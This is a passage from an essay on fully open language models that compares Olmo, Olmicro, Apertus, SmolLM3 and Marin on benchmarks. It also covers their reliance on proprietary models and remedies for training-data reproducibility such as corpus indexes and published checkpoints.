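| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | About 1.4 million |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.27 trillion | About 21,500 for pretraining |
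| Marin | In training in October 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 18 trillion | About 1.7 million (estimate) |

The two estimates use the formula *C* = 6*ND* and assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The other projects used several types of chip, so their GPU-hours are not directly comparable.

The Allen Institute (Ai2) released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern successor to Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models that share one design and training recipe. The release includes the data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest model, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Like Puro-2B, it can be trained on a university budget.

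The largest Olmicro model averaged 56.5 on Ai2's tests, while SmolLM3 averaged 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 designed these tests for its own Olmo models, so they might favour Olmicro. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, Olmicro performs worse than some base models that focus on mathematics and code, and newer models such as Qwen3.5 do better overall with documents of 32,000 tokens.

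For larger models, the best comparison is between Olmo 3.1 Think and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues report scores on 16 tests, and Olmo leads on seven:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1% | 37.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% | 90.2% |
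| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5% | 67.3% |

Olmo's developers used about a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen3-32B's developers, but released their model more than seven months later. A newer Qwen model of the same size, which also accepts images, beat Olmo on 11 of the 16 tests.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and data documentation for Apertus. The centre contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and to research on other models, according to Swisscom (2025). In October 2026 the team released version 1.5, after training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion.

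On its website, the project calls Apertus competitive with the best open models of its size, but Xu and colleagues write in its technical report that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". The report is more convincing because, in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the first 70-billion-weight Apertus scored 70.2% on MMLU, compared with 84.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, an older model less than half its size.

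Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported that Apertus had weaknesses on important tasks but was downloaded four million times in its first year. Ibrahim also reported that AI Singapore chose Apertus for a version of its own SEA-LION model partly because it needed to know exactly what data the developers had used.

Hugging Face published SmolLM3's weights, training settings and the list of public datasets used at each stage. It reported that the model beat Llama-3.2-3B and was competitive with somewhat larger models such as Qwen3-4B. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on data curation, estimates that Qwen3-4B took about 4.5 times as much computation to train as SmolLM3.

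Linåker and colleagues note that most open model projects publish their work only after finishing it. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, makes its research public from the first day, including its discussions, code, data sources and failed experiments. DeepSeek, by contrast, disclosed its unsuccessful attempts with small models only after R1 had succeeded. Marin's makers reported in 2025 that their first model, with 8 billion weights, beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests. Their 535-billion-weight model was still in training in October 2026, so it could not yet show whether a fully open project can compete at that size.

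AMD's Instella-MoE, from September 2026, is another sign that the gap can close for small models. It uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights per token, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* gives average scores that match or exceed those of open-weight models that use a similar number per token.

These projects are good evidence that developers can publish their data and still build useful models with up to about 70 billion weights. It is harder to tell how much openness lowers their quality. Qwen3-32B's training took about six times as much computation as Olmo 3's, which could easily explain why Qwen3-32B leads on some tests. To measure this, someone would have to train two models with the same design and budget, one on data developers can share and one on all the data they can obtain.

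Outside researchers have also used the published data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a study that traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training text and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. Ai2 says others have found gaps in the models' medical knowledge and cases where the models reuse human-written text. Ai2 has an interest in advertising such work, but tracing an ability to particular training text does require access to that text.

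### Dependence on other companies' models

Fully open projects often rely on models that are not fully open. For example, the Olmo 3 team published the pairs of better and worse answers it used in post-training, but it generated the better answers with Qwen3-32B and the worse ones with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Anyone can train on these pairs or generate similar ones from Qwen's public weights, but nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's training data. If Qwen had memorised test questions, reworded versions of some could have passed into Olmo's data, and a search for the exact questions might miss them.

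Lin and colleagues discuss this problem at length in Project Greenhouse but do not settle it. They suspect that much depends on whether a team uses the outside model once or needs it throughout training. If a team publishes 100,000 solutions written by a proprietary model, others can repeat the training even after the company retires the model, although they cannot regenerate the solutions or find out what a different prompt would have produced. If the team instead uses the proprietary model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, nobody can repeat the run without access to the same version.

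DR Tulu, an AI research assistant from Ai2, depends on two other models. Its developers released the weights, data and code, but they started from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and trained it partly on examples generated with OpenAI's GPT-5. Lin and colleagues therefore do not count DR Tulu as fully open.

The Waterloo group's own model, Gaggle, reorders search results to put the most relevant documents first. The group pretrained it on a public corpus called ClimbMix, then fine-tuned it on RLHN-250K, a public set of searches paired with relevant and irrelevant documents. They say this recipe needs no artificial data or outside teacher model. However, the makers of RLHN-250K had used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to correct wrong labels, so proprietary models had already influenced the data used to fine-tune Gaggle.

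Lin and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they have just moved the dependency to an earlier stage. They reply that people can inspect and remove individual examples in a dataset, which they cannot do with weights. This helps someone who wants to delete a bad label, but it is less useful for finding out why GPT-4o assigned that label or whether its labels share a bias.

RLHN-250K also outperformed a larger dataset that has no such corrections. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well a system ranks documents, the score with RLHN-250K was 0.023 higher on one group of tests and 0.074 higher on another. The corrections may have contributed, but it also covers more subjects, including two from the second group of tests, so these gains don't measure how much the proprietary model helped.

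The team then used Gaggle itself to remove doubtful labels. This raised the score on the second group from 0.544 to 0.548, slightly more than the usual variation between runs. Training a new version to copy Gaggle's scores did not clearly improve the result further. A model can therefore do some label cleaning without an outside teacher, though the benefit here was small.

Lin and colleagues ran both training steps of their main model and repeated the fine-tuning to measure how much the results varied. They did not rebuild ClimbMix or RLHN-250K, or rerun the pretraining of the checkpoint they took from Karpathy. Their results show that a small group can build a competitive search component from public materials. It is still unclear whether a small group could build a complete search agent this way, and they say a frontier model might have to coordinate the work.

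### Partial remedies

A developer that cannot publish everything can still restore some kinds of reproducibility:

| Remedy | Re-evaluation | Exact rerun | Equivalent retraining | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source list and processing code | Adds little | Only with the recipe, and if every source survives unchanged | Restores much of it | Lets others vary the data deliberately |
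| Access for vetted researchers | Helps them explain scores | Possible for them alone | Possible for them alone | Helps explain failures |
| Searchable index of the corpus | Helps detect contamination | No | No | Helps explain failures |
| Checkpoints | Extends it to earlier stages | Only with the data and the optimiser's saved state | Saves part of the cost | Lets others test claims about how training works |
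| Publicly funded run with a full release | Yes, for the public model | Yes, if training is deterministic | Yes, for the public model | Provides another model to test |

*Source lists and processing code* would have let RedPajama's developers avoid most of their guesses about LLaMA's data. A source list works best if it points to an archive such as Common Crawl, because live web pages change and disappear. If the archive still has the same pages and the filters are deterministic, outsiders can recover exactly the same web text without the developer distributing any of it. But archives remove pages on request, so the recoverable text may shrink over time.

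*Access for vetted researchers* suits medical records and other private data. Researchers could run programs on the developer's computers and take away only the results. DeepSeek did something similar when it gave its training data to *Nature*'s referees. Readers still have to trust the people who had access. Tan and colleagues also warn that outside evaluators of closed models may be monitored, can lose their access and often cannot tell which version they are testing. An independent body should choose the researchers, since a developer could favour people unlikely to embarrass it.

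A searchable index lets outsiders look for a phrase without downloading the corpus. One method lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The software finds the first occurrence by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 comparisons for the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's training mix. It finds the last occurrence the same way, with about 43 more, and counts the entries from first to last.

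Researchers could search an index of Qwen2.5-Math's training data for all 500 MATH-500 problems in an afternoon. But an index can leak the text it is meant to protect. Even if it returned only counts, someone could recover text by starting with a known phrase and trying different next words until one gave a count above zero. The developer could slow this down by limiting the number of searches, and could exclude private records altogether.

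Checkpoints contain no readable text, so copyright, supplier contracts and hosting costs give developers little reason to withhold them. A developer that published them would let others run experiments like Mao and colleagues' without releasing its training data. Lin and colleagues also mention Gensyn's Open-1B, released in September 2026 with its data, checkpoints and software for replaying individual training steps. Inspectors can use such software to check small parts of a training run, but Open-1B also relies on a library that Gensyn had not released.

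Publicly funded training runs have produced several of the most open models. BLOOM's makers used a French public supercomputer, EleutherAI an American one and the Apertus team a Swiss one. Tan and colleagues argue that Europe has spread its resources too thinly across models for separate languages, leaving no single project with enough computing power to build a frontier model. They want governments to fund data, post-training and the running of models as well as pretraining.

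Researchers can study a public model completely, but this cannot show them what a company did with its own model. They could train one version of a public model with worked solutions containing code and another without them, then test whether random rewards improve each version's mathematics. If the rewards helped only the version trained on those solutions, the code explanation for Qwen would become more plausible. Researchers would still need Alibaba's data to find out whether Qwen had learned from such solutions.
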